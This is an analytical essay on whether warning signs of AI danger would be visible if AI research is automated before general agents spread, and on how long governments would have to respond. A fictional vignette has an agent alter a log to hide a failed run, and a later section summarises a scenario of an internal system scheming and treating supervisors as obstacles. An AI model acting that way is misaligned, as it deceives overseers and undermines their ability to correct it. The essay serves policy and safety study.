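# Warning Signs of AI Danger: Automated Research First or General Agents First

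## The two orders of AI progress and what makes a warning usable

Artificial intelligence (AI) could transform society by more than one route. It might spread first through ordinary work and home life, answering customers, keeping accounts and writing software, so that millions of people see what it does well and badly. Or it might first take over the work of researchers, especially those who build AI, inside a handful of companies, while most other jobs go on much as before. Many scientists fear that very capable AI could do severe harm, from help with biological attacks to a complete loss of human control over the systems. If they are right, the order matters because the public and governments would get different evidence of the danger on each route, possibly at different times.

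In a generality-first ordering, general agents spread among consumers and businesses before AI can automate research. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives economic reasons to expect agents to matter most in ordinary labour. In a science-first ordering, AI automates research, especially AI research at the companies that build it, before general agents do much of the economy's ordinary work.

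*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws nearly the same contrast under other names. On its "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress keeps accelerating. Extremely advanced agents then arrive while institutions are still much as they are today. On its "turbocharged economy" path, agents drive growth across many sectors, people learn by trial and error how to handle them, and the explosion comes later. Forethought offers these paths as illustrations and adds a third, on which AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. It also thinks that people may be able to choose the order, since funders and governments can speed up some technologies before others.

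### Where the science-first picture comes from

The science-first picture owes much to Holden Karnofsky's 2021 blog post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. The post described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid arguments over "artificial general intelligence". He thought something narrower than a machine that can do everything would be enough to change the world.

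Karnofsky argued that innovation is limited because people still have to supply the ideas, even with help from computers, and the number of people grows slowly. AI would remove this limit if it could do all of a researcher's job, including finding better and cheaper ways to make more such AI. More ideas would yield more AI researchers, which would yield more ideas. Developers could copy the systems and run them at different speeds. Karnofsky thought this could work without superhuman systems, as long as they matched people at making more of themselves.

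He expected PASTA to emerge from many separate commercial AI systems rather than from a secret project. Each system would have its own revenue and user feedback, and the systems would take on broader tasks until some set of them could do everything in research that had once required a human. A PASTA developed this way would leave a long commercial record that outsiders could follow.

Automation of AI research itself is a narrower case, with the most serious consequences for warning. If AI sped up drug discovery, the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, factories and regulators, and many people would notice the change along the way. AI research has few such stages. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, gives several reasons why companies may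 automate AI research before most other work. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. An improved system can also start work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips take time to manufacture. Companies use such systems internally first, so outsiders may see little of the process.

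The same paper estimates how much the loop might speed up progress, using a quantity, r, that compares the growth of AI research labour with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Estimates from historical data put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a parliament that spent twelve months on a bill would pass it after ten years' worth. Chan and colleagues list shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that last for months as possible brakes, and they call the evidence preliminary and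 mixed.

### One year in each order

Both of the following years are fictional.

In the generality-first year, a claims handler at an insurance company has an agent in January that drafts her letters. By December she supervises six agents that settle claims, and two of her colleagues have lost their jobs. One weekend an agent pays the same claim forty times, and the whole office knows by Monday. A journalist hears about it from a customer, subscribes to the same product and reproduces the fault within hours. The minister for employment has redundancy figures by occupation, many angry letters and a select committee that wants to question the supplier. She has plenty of material, but she does not know whether a botched payment is evidence about the dangers of much stronger systems. At the company that makes the agent, a laboratory employee reads the fault reports with some embarrassment. In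 her own work the agents are still poor researchers. They can run an experiment that she has designed, but she wastes a lot of time when she lets them choose one.

In the science-first year, the claims handler uses a chatbot for her letters, as she did the year before, and thinks the fuss about AI was overdone. The journalist has a former employee who will not speak on the record and a company blog post with a chart that trends upward. He cannot test the system because the company does not sell it. The minister has flat unemployment figures, and her officials have read the same blog post as the journalist. The laboratory employee arrives each morning to find the results of several hundred experiments that agents devised, ran and interpreted overnight. In March she read most of the results, but by October she was reading summaries written by other agents. In June she noticed that an agent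 had altered a log to hide a failed run. She told the safety team, who added a monitor, but nobody outside the building heard about it.

The two orders are simplifications, and any given year can contain a good deal of both. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and several of those companies also sell general agents to the public. The skills overlap too, though nobody knows by how much. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at much else. Others expected developers to need costly new data and slow trial and error in each further field.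 If the second group is right, the laboratories would be automated some time before AI had any large effect outside them, and a government that knew this was happening could use that time.

General ability might not be conspicuous either. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives even odds that the gap will be shorter than ten years and a one-in-four chance that it will be under three. During a long gap, the claims handler's office could look ordinary even though the technology to replace it already existed, so the visibility of general AI in a generality-first world depends on how much people use it.

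### Warning signs, warning shots and legible evidence

The altered log in the fictional laboratory is a warning sign, meaning an observation that should raise an informed observer's estimate of serious danger from AI. An observation can be a warning sign even if everybody ignores it. A warning shot is a single alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move the public or officials to act. If the insurer's agents had instead shut down a country's card payments for a day, that might have been a warning shot.

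Writers do not use these terms consistently. The reference page *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes people more careful about later ones, and notes that others treat the two terms as synonyms. The stricter definition leaves no word for alarming events that do limited damage, which are the ones a government would most like to learn from. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) also applies "warning shot" to these smaller events, and counts one as successful only if effective action follows.

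Discussions of warning often confuse how clear the evidence is with how much time it leaves. The most helpful idea for separating them comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. His *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. It might fall years before any visible disaster. His *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* applies the idea to economic growth, which is about as public a measure as exists. The abilities that speed up a whole economy may differ from those that let an AI system, or a group of people with one, win a political or military contest. Growth also needs factories, products and years of adoption. Kokotajlo compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and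 dominated the oceans, yet world output did not really pick up until about 1850. Anyone who watched output for a sign of European dominance would have had clear evidence a century and a half late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he allows that the point of no return could equally come after growth takes off. Still, the example shows that excellent evidence can come too late to be useful. The altered log, by contrast, came early enough for the safety team to respond, but no journalist or minister ever heard of it.

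Evidence is legible if people outside the developer can see it, trace it to AI, check it and understand it. Evidence can have some of these properties without the others.

The most basic requirement for a usable warning is that people can see it, and much of what matters about research automation doesn't meet that requirement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes measures including staff surveys, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. For third parties who must rely on public sources, it identifies two feasible starting points: the number of researchers a company employs and how the company divides its computing power.

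Harm that everyone can see may still be hard to trace to AI. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that AI's role in it remained unconfirmed. A pandemic would be even harder to trace to AI, according to the same essay. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign that AI was used.

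A warning sign can be checked if somebody with no stake in the answer can repeat the measurement or inspect the records. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a new, higher trend in AI capability with its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An official who has only the two published results cannot tell which is the better guide.

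Warning signs can be hard to understand, even for experts. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the public to a racetrack spectator who cannot tell a car going 150 miles an hour from one going 400. Toner and colleagues recount that at the Georgetown workshop, people who expected slow progress could cite models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard as proof of a deep limit. People who expected fast progress could blame the same failures on poor software tools that someone would soon fix, so more data of that kind would not have settled the argument.

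### Usable time

Time has to come into the account as well, and a simple sum is enough to do it. Usable time is the interval from the first sign to the point after which action no longer helps, minus four delays:

usable time = interval − (noticing + attributing + deciding + implementing)

The interval starts when anyone could first observe the sign, even someone inside a laboratory. Noticing therefore includes the disclosure lag, the time between an event inside or caused by a developer and the day the public learns of it. Attributing means establishing that AI was responsible. Deciding covers the argument over what to do, and implementing covers everything between the decision and its effect, such as hiring inspectors or fitting safeguards.

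In an invented example, a sign appears 24 months before the point of no return. Officials need 3 months to notice it, 3 to attribute it to AI, 12 to decide on a remedy and 12 to implement it. These delays add up to 30 months, so usable time is minus 6 months, meaning the remedy takes effect 6 months too late. Now suppose a different sign appears 6 months after the first but leaves much less to argue about.

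| Months (invented figures) | Early, ambiguous sign | Later, clearer sign |
|---|---|---|
| Interval before the point of no return | 24 | 18 |
| Noticing | 3 | 1 |
| Attributing | 3 | 1 |
| Deciding | 12 | 3 |
| Implementing | 12 | 12 |
| Usable time | −6 | 1 |

The later sign is better by 7 months, because it comes 6 months closer to the point of no return but shortens the first three delays by a total of 13 months. A clearer sign is better whenever it saves more time than is lost by waiting for it. But clarity does little to shorten the last delay, implementation, since training an inspector takes about as long after a vivid event as after a dull one. If implementation takes 12 months, a sign that comes 11 months before the point of no return is too late even if everyone understands it immediately.

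Adding up the delays oversimplifies the problem. They can overlap, and they depend on the remedy, since a company can switch off one system in an afternoon but a treaty takes years. Nobody can put an exact date on the end of the interval either. Kokotajlo expects a gradual loss of influence rather than a single day, and *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that people might pass the point without realising it. In a science-first ordering, the end could also move closer while officials deliberate, if the AI systems that produced the sign were speeding up work on their successors. In a generality-first ordering, the first two delays might be short and the third long, because a minister who has watched agents botch insurance payments may turn to consumer law and not consider the risk of losing control of AI.

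Governments can shorten the implementing delay before any clear sign appears. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The table leaves out this use of an early, ambiguous sign, which may be too weak to justify a costly restriction but strong enough for a ministry to start drafting the law and training inspectors. If this preparation cut the implementing delay from 12 months to 4, the later sign in the table would leave 9 months instead of 1.

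## The argument that early general agents give visible warning

A ministry will find it easier to draft laws and train inspectors in advance if voters already care about AI. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave a reason to expect that voters will. They thought AI was very unlikely to change the world mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D). The opposite view is common among the heads of AI companies, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all named scientific progress as one of the main benefits they expect. Erdil and Barnett thought that nobody had supported this view with rigorous economics.

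### From wages to public opinion

Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American workers' hourly output rose by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of the rise came from more and better equipment. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after economists account for extra labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of those points to R&D funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research, which has a smaller budget but seems to benefit more people outside the project. On this estimate, R&D accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how between firms account for much of the rest.

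The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D, so a developer looking for revenue would do best to automate general labour. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times as much as 1% more R&D would. R&D is also less attractive as a business because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the firm that paid for it. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to make more money from agents that can browse the web and operate office software than from systems that can reason like a Nobel laureate.

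This would not settle which comes first if research were much easier to automate than other work, so Erdil and Barnett examined the tasks in one research job. O\*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that a person could do 6 of them, including writing papers and applying for grants, by abstract reasoning alone, meaning with language, logic or mathematics. Only one of those 6 is among the five tasks that the survey ranks as most important. They found a similar pattern when they had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. To do the whole of such a job, an AI system would have to operate software, work with colleagues, keep long projects on course and handle physical objects. They argue that by the time such a system existed, AI would already have taken over a large share of routine jobs.

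Erdil and Barnett conclude that the effects of AI will probably be "diffuse and salient". Automation would spread across much of the economy, and most people would notice because so many workers would lose their jobs. This would happen before AI brought explosive growth or large gains in human lifespan. Erdil and Barnett therefore think it is a mistake to assume that public opinion will stay roughly as it is until AI transforms the world, because several waves of displacement will have changed it by then. They expect the process to last years or even decades. If they are right, voters would have argued about AI through several elections before governments faced their hardest decisions about it.

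This picture is attractive to anyone who worries about whether AI danger will come with warning, but it depends on two assumptions that need checking. The first is that the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work follows from the value of ordinary labour. The second is that automating ordinary labour will have effects people can see.

### Does the argument cover AI research?

Erdil and Barnett address the objection that their figures understate the value of R&D. Firms may spend little on research because others reap the benefits, or because researchers chasing the same result get in each other's way, in which case low spending would be a poor guide to research's value. They calculate that even if R&D were responsible for all growth in total factor productivity, 1% more spending on it would raise output by about 0.3%, half the figure for labour.

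The conclusion may not follow from these numbers, because the total value of a kind of work does not determine when AI will take it over or how dangerous the result would be. A government in an arms race might care more about a modest advance in chip design or cyberattack than about a much larger gain in retail productivity. Karnofsky's PASTA scenario centres on research automation, but when he reviewed objections to his own case in *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that AI able to do 99% of research might speed it up far less than AI able to do all of it, because people would still slow down the last 1%. He thought that fully automating a few activities could be enough, though. If AI could develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, each would help to make more of the others, and a system with harmful goals might gain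 access to dangerous amounts of energy and materials. The mines and robot factories in this scenario would be hard to hide, however.

The point about profits is also weaker for research on AI itself. A company that finds a cheaper way to train its models can keep the method secret and use it in its next product, so it captures much more of the value than Erdil and Barnett's averages suggest.

Their medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, who handles no toxic materials and prepares no tissue samples. An AI researcher's experiments are computer programs, and the results arrive as files. The main obstacles to automating the job are therefore using software, keeping a long project coherent and cooperating with other people. An agent needs those same abilities to replace a claims handler or a project manager, so a weaker version of the argument still holds. AI that could do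 all of an AI researcher's job could probably do many other desk jobs, though not physical work such as rewiring a house. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how far the skills needed for AI research overlap with those needed for other jobs.

Even if the skills overlapped completely, companies might still use agents on research first. Early agents may be expensive to run, which would make them most useful as substitutes for highly paid workers such as AI researchers. Research also tolerates mistakes better than most work. An agent that proposes a hundred experiments may be worth using even if it is wrong about ninety-nine of them, but no insurer could use one that mishandled every tenth claim. Few rules stop an AI company from using its own model on its own code, whereas a hospital or a bank has to satisfy a regulator. Erdil and Barnett therefore seem to have a good argument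 for the late automation of biology and a much weaker one for the late automation of AI research.

They do have a separate reply for AI research, which is that testing ideas takes computing power. The reply depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output however plentiful the others are. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If researchers' effort and computing power were no easier to substitute for each other than that, they think an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before it had made AI ten times more efficient. They admit they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

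### Weak links and the quiet economy

Applying the same concept to the whole economy leads to a much less conspicuous future than the one Erdil and Barnett describe. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so the tasks done worst limit the whole. In the January 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they simulated an economy in which automation keeps accelerating, and found output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration. By 2060 the gain was 19%, which they lowered to 13% in their March draft.

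A simple formula in the paper shows why the gains are so small. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks,

GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti take half of that, or one third of the total, as the share of cognitive work that a person could do remotely at a computer. The formula gives these gains:

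| Work at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

With σ at 0.3, AI could do all the cognitive work in the country perfectly and GDP would rise by less than a fifth, because people would still have to do the rest of the work at their usual speed. The table also shows that the gain depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows well. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, and that change alone cuts the gain from cognitive work by more than half. They got another important input, the share of tasks that firms had automated in each period, by asking ChatGPT. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that their results may change.

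Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations matter more for warning than the 4% does. They simulate three futures. In the first, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the second, people always have to do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls towards the slow rate at which people improve at them. In the third, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a government could not tell from its national accounts which one it was on. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) sums up such results as a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

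The March draft adds a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, which any government would notice. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between. Their work therefore does not rule out an obvious economic warning, but it makes relying on one unsafe.

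History provides some support for the quiet case. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relays Jones's point that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at around 2% a year. AI abilities could likewise improve steeply for a decade with little visible effect on GDP.

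Jobs might give a muddled signal as well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026) recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can become more valuable if the remaining tasks are still necessary. Jones expects drivers to do worse, since AI may take over their whole job. An official looking for evidence of displacement would be reassured by radiology but might not be by taxi driving.

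Erdil and Barnett's political conclusion could still be right, because voters do not form their opinions from GDP figures. An economy only 4% above its old path in 2040 could still contain ruined occupations, angry unions and many people who use agents every day. The job figures, which come later, are a better test than GDP. But Erdil and Barnett predict enough displacement that most people would find it highly disruptive, and if weak links hold it back, public opinion may move later or less than they expect. Some people may simply get used to AI, and even a large shift in opinion could be about retraining or taxes rather than the control of much stronger systems.

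AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on the economy. Jones argues in the working paper of the same title that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because large gains require improving nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker needs to break only one. He gives the example of a system with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a malicious user could use to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such a system would add very little to GDP, judging by the first row of the table. The long delay before explosive growth helps only with risks that grow in step with the economy. That weakens the more hopeful suggestion in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, that the delay may give humanity time to deal with the existential risks of AI.

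Some critics think the weak links will not last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but expects robots to do general physical labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. Human labour would then stop being the bottleneck, and the economy would be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. The argument relies on a bold forecast, and the blog has more evidence for rapid progress in cognitive tasks than in physical ones. If the forecast is right, the economic warning would be unmistakable but would last only a few years.

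Jones and Tonetti's model is also limited because it does not allow AI research to be automated ahead of other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that most economists who study AI leave out the loop in which AI improves AI. Jones and Tonetti do include a feedback loop between automation and new ideas, but they assume that a single process of automation covers both research and ordinary production. Their model therefore describes something close to a generality-first ordering in which AI spreads slowly. It does not estimate what the public would see in a science-first ordering, where the gap between AI's abilities and its visible effects could be even wider.

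### Gradual release as a policy

If economic changes don't give reliable warning, developers could give people direct experience of AI instead. OpenAI has long defended its releases on these grounds. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adapt the economy and write regulations. A gradual transition also lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

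OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* ties it to a belief about how AI progresses. If AGI arrived in one jump, developers could practice for it only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, which is how OpenAI explains its decision to hold back its GPT-2 language model at first. The company now sees a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

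This argument has merit. People soon notice a fault in a product with millions of users, as with the insurer's agent that paid one claim forty times, and outsiders can reproduce it. The argument also suits OpenAI because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes, learning from products on the market fits well with a strategy of selling them. It may still be true, but people outside the company have reason to ask for evidence beyond its own assurance.

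The argument is also ambiguous about who learns. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on one problem for a long time. During limited use inside the company, staff saw kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. The company said that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, and it clearly worked as a way of finding faults. But all of this happened inside the company, and legislators and the public could not adapt to anything until OpenAI chose to publish. An episode like this therefore supports cautious engineering but does little to support the claim that release prepares society.

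Iterative deployment prepares society best when each public model resembles the next one and is released soon after the developer's own staff begin using it. It therefore works best when progress is already fairly gradual. If internal systems become much more capable than public ones, users become familiar with technology that its developers have already replaced. OpenAI makes a related point in *AI progress and recommendations*. The company writes that typical regulation may not achieve much if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, develops and spreads too fast for society to adjust in the normal way. In that case, it would instead seek to work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

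### Popular products and the pace of the race

The products that show people what AI can do also earn money to build stronger AI. Erdil and Barnett's own case implies that the sums could be enormous. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the world's pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture if it could automate everything. Epoch's researchers put similar values into a growth model and found that the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitments of the period. They treat this figure as a puzzle to explain rather than a forecast, but it indicates how strongly successful agents could attract capital.

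Revenue from agents can pay for chips and data centres, which allow developers to train better agents. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* quotes a passage in which Erdil says this loop matters more than the automation of software research. He includes investment in capital and chip production among the ways broad automation would lead to further automation. In his view, the wide deployment that makes AI visible is also a main cause of faster progress.

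Competition adds to the pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report, described a clause letting the company change its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without similar protections, and linked it to the pressure on commercial developers to release models quickly. In his May slides, Jones makes the economic argument that AI companies race faster than is good for the rest of the world because they do not bear the full cost of the risks they impose on it. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety.

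Popular agents could increase or reduce usable time. Suppose, hypothetically, that they shorten the delays in noticing and attributing a danger from six months to two. The public would still lose two months overall, despite having seen more, if revenue from those agents brought the point of no return forward by six months, but would gain three months if it brought that point forward by only one. Nobody has measured how much revenue brings the point forward, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so with confidence, since investors fund AI on expectations as well as sales. Serving customers also occupies chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a developer kept its agents off the market but its backers were willing to pay for the research anyway, the race might slow very little, and the public would lose its experience of the technology.

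## The argument that research automation could advance unseen

A developer that kept its best systems off the market would also make AI progress harder to measure. When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, compare its scores with those of earlier models and extend the trend. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the last decade of progress has been publicly visible and fairly predictable, which gave governments some chance to prepare. Their report for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, considers a future in which companies deploy their most advanced systems only internally and use them for AI research. Outsiders would then be unable to measure progress just as it sped up and the old trend became unreliable.

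The argument depends on companies withholding their best models while progress accelerates. If progress kept its old pace, analysts could extend the old trend and be roughly right about the withheld models. Public tests would show an acceleration within months if companies kept releasing their best models. Stix and colleagues expect both to happen together, because a system that can do the work of AI researchers may be most valuable to its own developer, and selling it would help competitors catch up.

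In one illustration of the acceleration, a company's algorithms improve threefold a year, so after twelve months it needs only a third of the computing power to get the same result. An AI system then raises the rate to ninefold a year. Since the square root of nine is three, a year's progress at the old pace now takes six months. The company has a strong incentive to replace each system quickly with a better one, which leaves little time for checks. It also has less commercial reason to test a system that only its own staff use, because no customers will leave if the system misbehaves.

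Stix and colleagues fear that people could lose control of AI built in this way. A system might scheme, covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. In their example, a company tells a system to improve AI research, and the results are so good that the company gives it more computing power and freedom. The system comes to treat ethics reviews and human supervisors as obstacles to its task. If it also helps design its successors, the developers may discover the problem only when they can no longer correct it. An obedient system could be dangerous too, because the few people who direct it might gain enough economic or military power to override an elected government. In either case, outsiders might get no warning, since better software alone could drive the explosion without a visible rush to build new data centres.

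Releasing a model publicly would give outsiders only some of the information they need. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), the most important factor is whether a company uses a model for sensitive work such as AI research, and it makes little difference whether the public can use it too. The claims handler could be using the same model that runs ten thousand experiments a night in the laboratory. Public tests would show her how capable it was, but not what the company did with it. Those uses affect her later because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains, internal choices that outsiders cannot examine determine which products the public will get and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers also know little about how companies develop and use their most advanced models, especially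 the ones they use internally.

### The release gap

Internal models are usually somewhat ahead of public ones, since a company has to train and test a model before it can sell it. The size of the gap depends on the length of the lead and on how fast AI is improving. If internal models lead public ones by L months, and capability doubles every D months, then

capability of internal models ÷ capability of public models = 2^(L ÷ D)

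If internal models are six months ahead of public ones and capability doubles every four months, the internal models are 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lead stays the same, they are 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

| Doubling time (D) | Growth in a year | Gap if L = 2 months | Gap if L = 4 months | Gap if L = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
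| 4 months | 8× | 1.4× | 2× | 2.8× |
| 2 months | 64× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| 1 month | 4,096× | 4× | 16× | 64× |

The accelerated company in Stix and colleagues' example, at ninefold growth a year, is close to the second row. The last row is extreme, but Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought considers something near it possible, a thousandfold gain in one year, or a doubling about every five weeks.

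The formula helps explain why progress can look smooth to a company's staff and abrupt to everyone else. If a company releases its best model every six months and capability doubles every four, each release is 2.8 times as capable as the one before. Suppose research automation then cuts the doubling time to one month. The staff see capability double every month, which is very fast but involves no sudden break. The public sees nothing new for six months and then gets a model 64 times as capable as the last. An analyst who relied on the old trend would have expected 2.8 times and been too low by a factor of 23, even though the company had hidden nothing and kept to its usual schedule.

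If the doubling time were one month, the company would have to shorten its lead to six weeks to keep the gap at 2.8. That would be difficult, because safety tests take time and a more dangerous model needs more of them. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore warns that well-meant delays may leave society further behind. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which went into internal use on 24 February 2026 and was still not public four months later. The post recommends that developers delay release only if they also slow down development and internal use. It concedes that early release lets rivals use the model to speed up their own research and may help people who want to build weapons.

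It is uncertain how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In 2025, most of the researchers who spoke to Transformer thought that the best internal models were only one release ahead. Companies' valuations depend on seeming to have the best technology, which gives them a reason to release it, and Ege Erdil said that companies had not released better models because "they don't have it". In the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Delaney and Acharya (2025) noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the company would not release it for months.

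More recent accounts suggest a larger gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and a dispute over whether to keep future frontier models permanently internal. Neither company has announced such a policy. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian news report, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only a week earlier. The gap between internal and public models may therefore widen even as the public ones improve.

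No single number captures capability, though all this arithmetic assumes one does, and the choice of number matters a great deal. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball mentions a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing power adds one "nine" of reliability, taking a model from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. On that rule, a 64-fold improvement would cut a model's failure rate on a simple task from 10% to about 0.16%. Somebody who asked it single questions might barely notice. But if a job had 100 such steps and one mistake ruined it, the chance of success would rise from almost nothing to about 85%, assuming the mistakes were independent.

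Progress can also seem sudden to people inside a lab. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal scores for how well its models predict unseen data. The scores improved gradually, but the staff were still surprised by what the model could do. According to his account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when an upgraded model began to answer long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

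### Whether a company could keep it secret

A release gap can open unintentionally, but a company might also choose to say nothing about an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would release systems that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the reasons they gave are more useful than the numbers, which are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

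Twelve of the researchers mentioned competitive advantage and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One thought that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a company would lose money by using its chips to serve ordinary customers. Six mentioned security, including the risk that others would copy the model. Rivals that did not know about the breakthrough would also have less reason to speed up. A company might worry that its government would close the project or take it over, and the government might want secrecy too if it saw the technology as a military asset.

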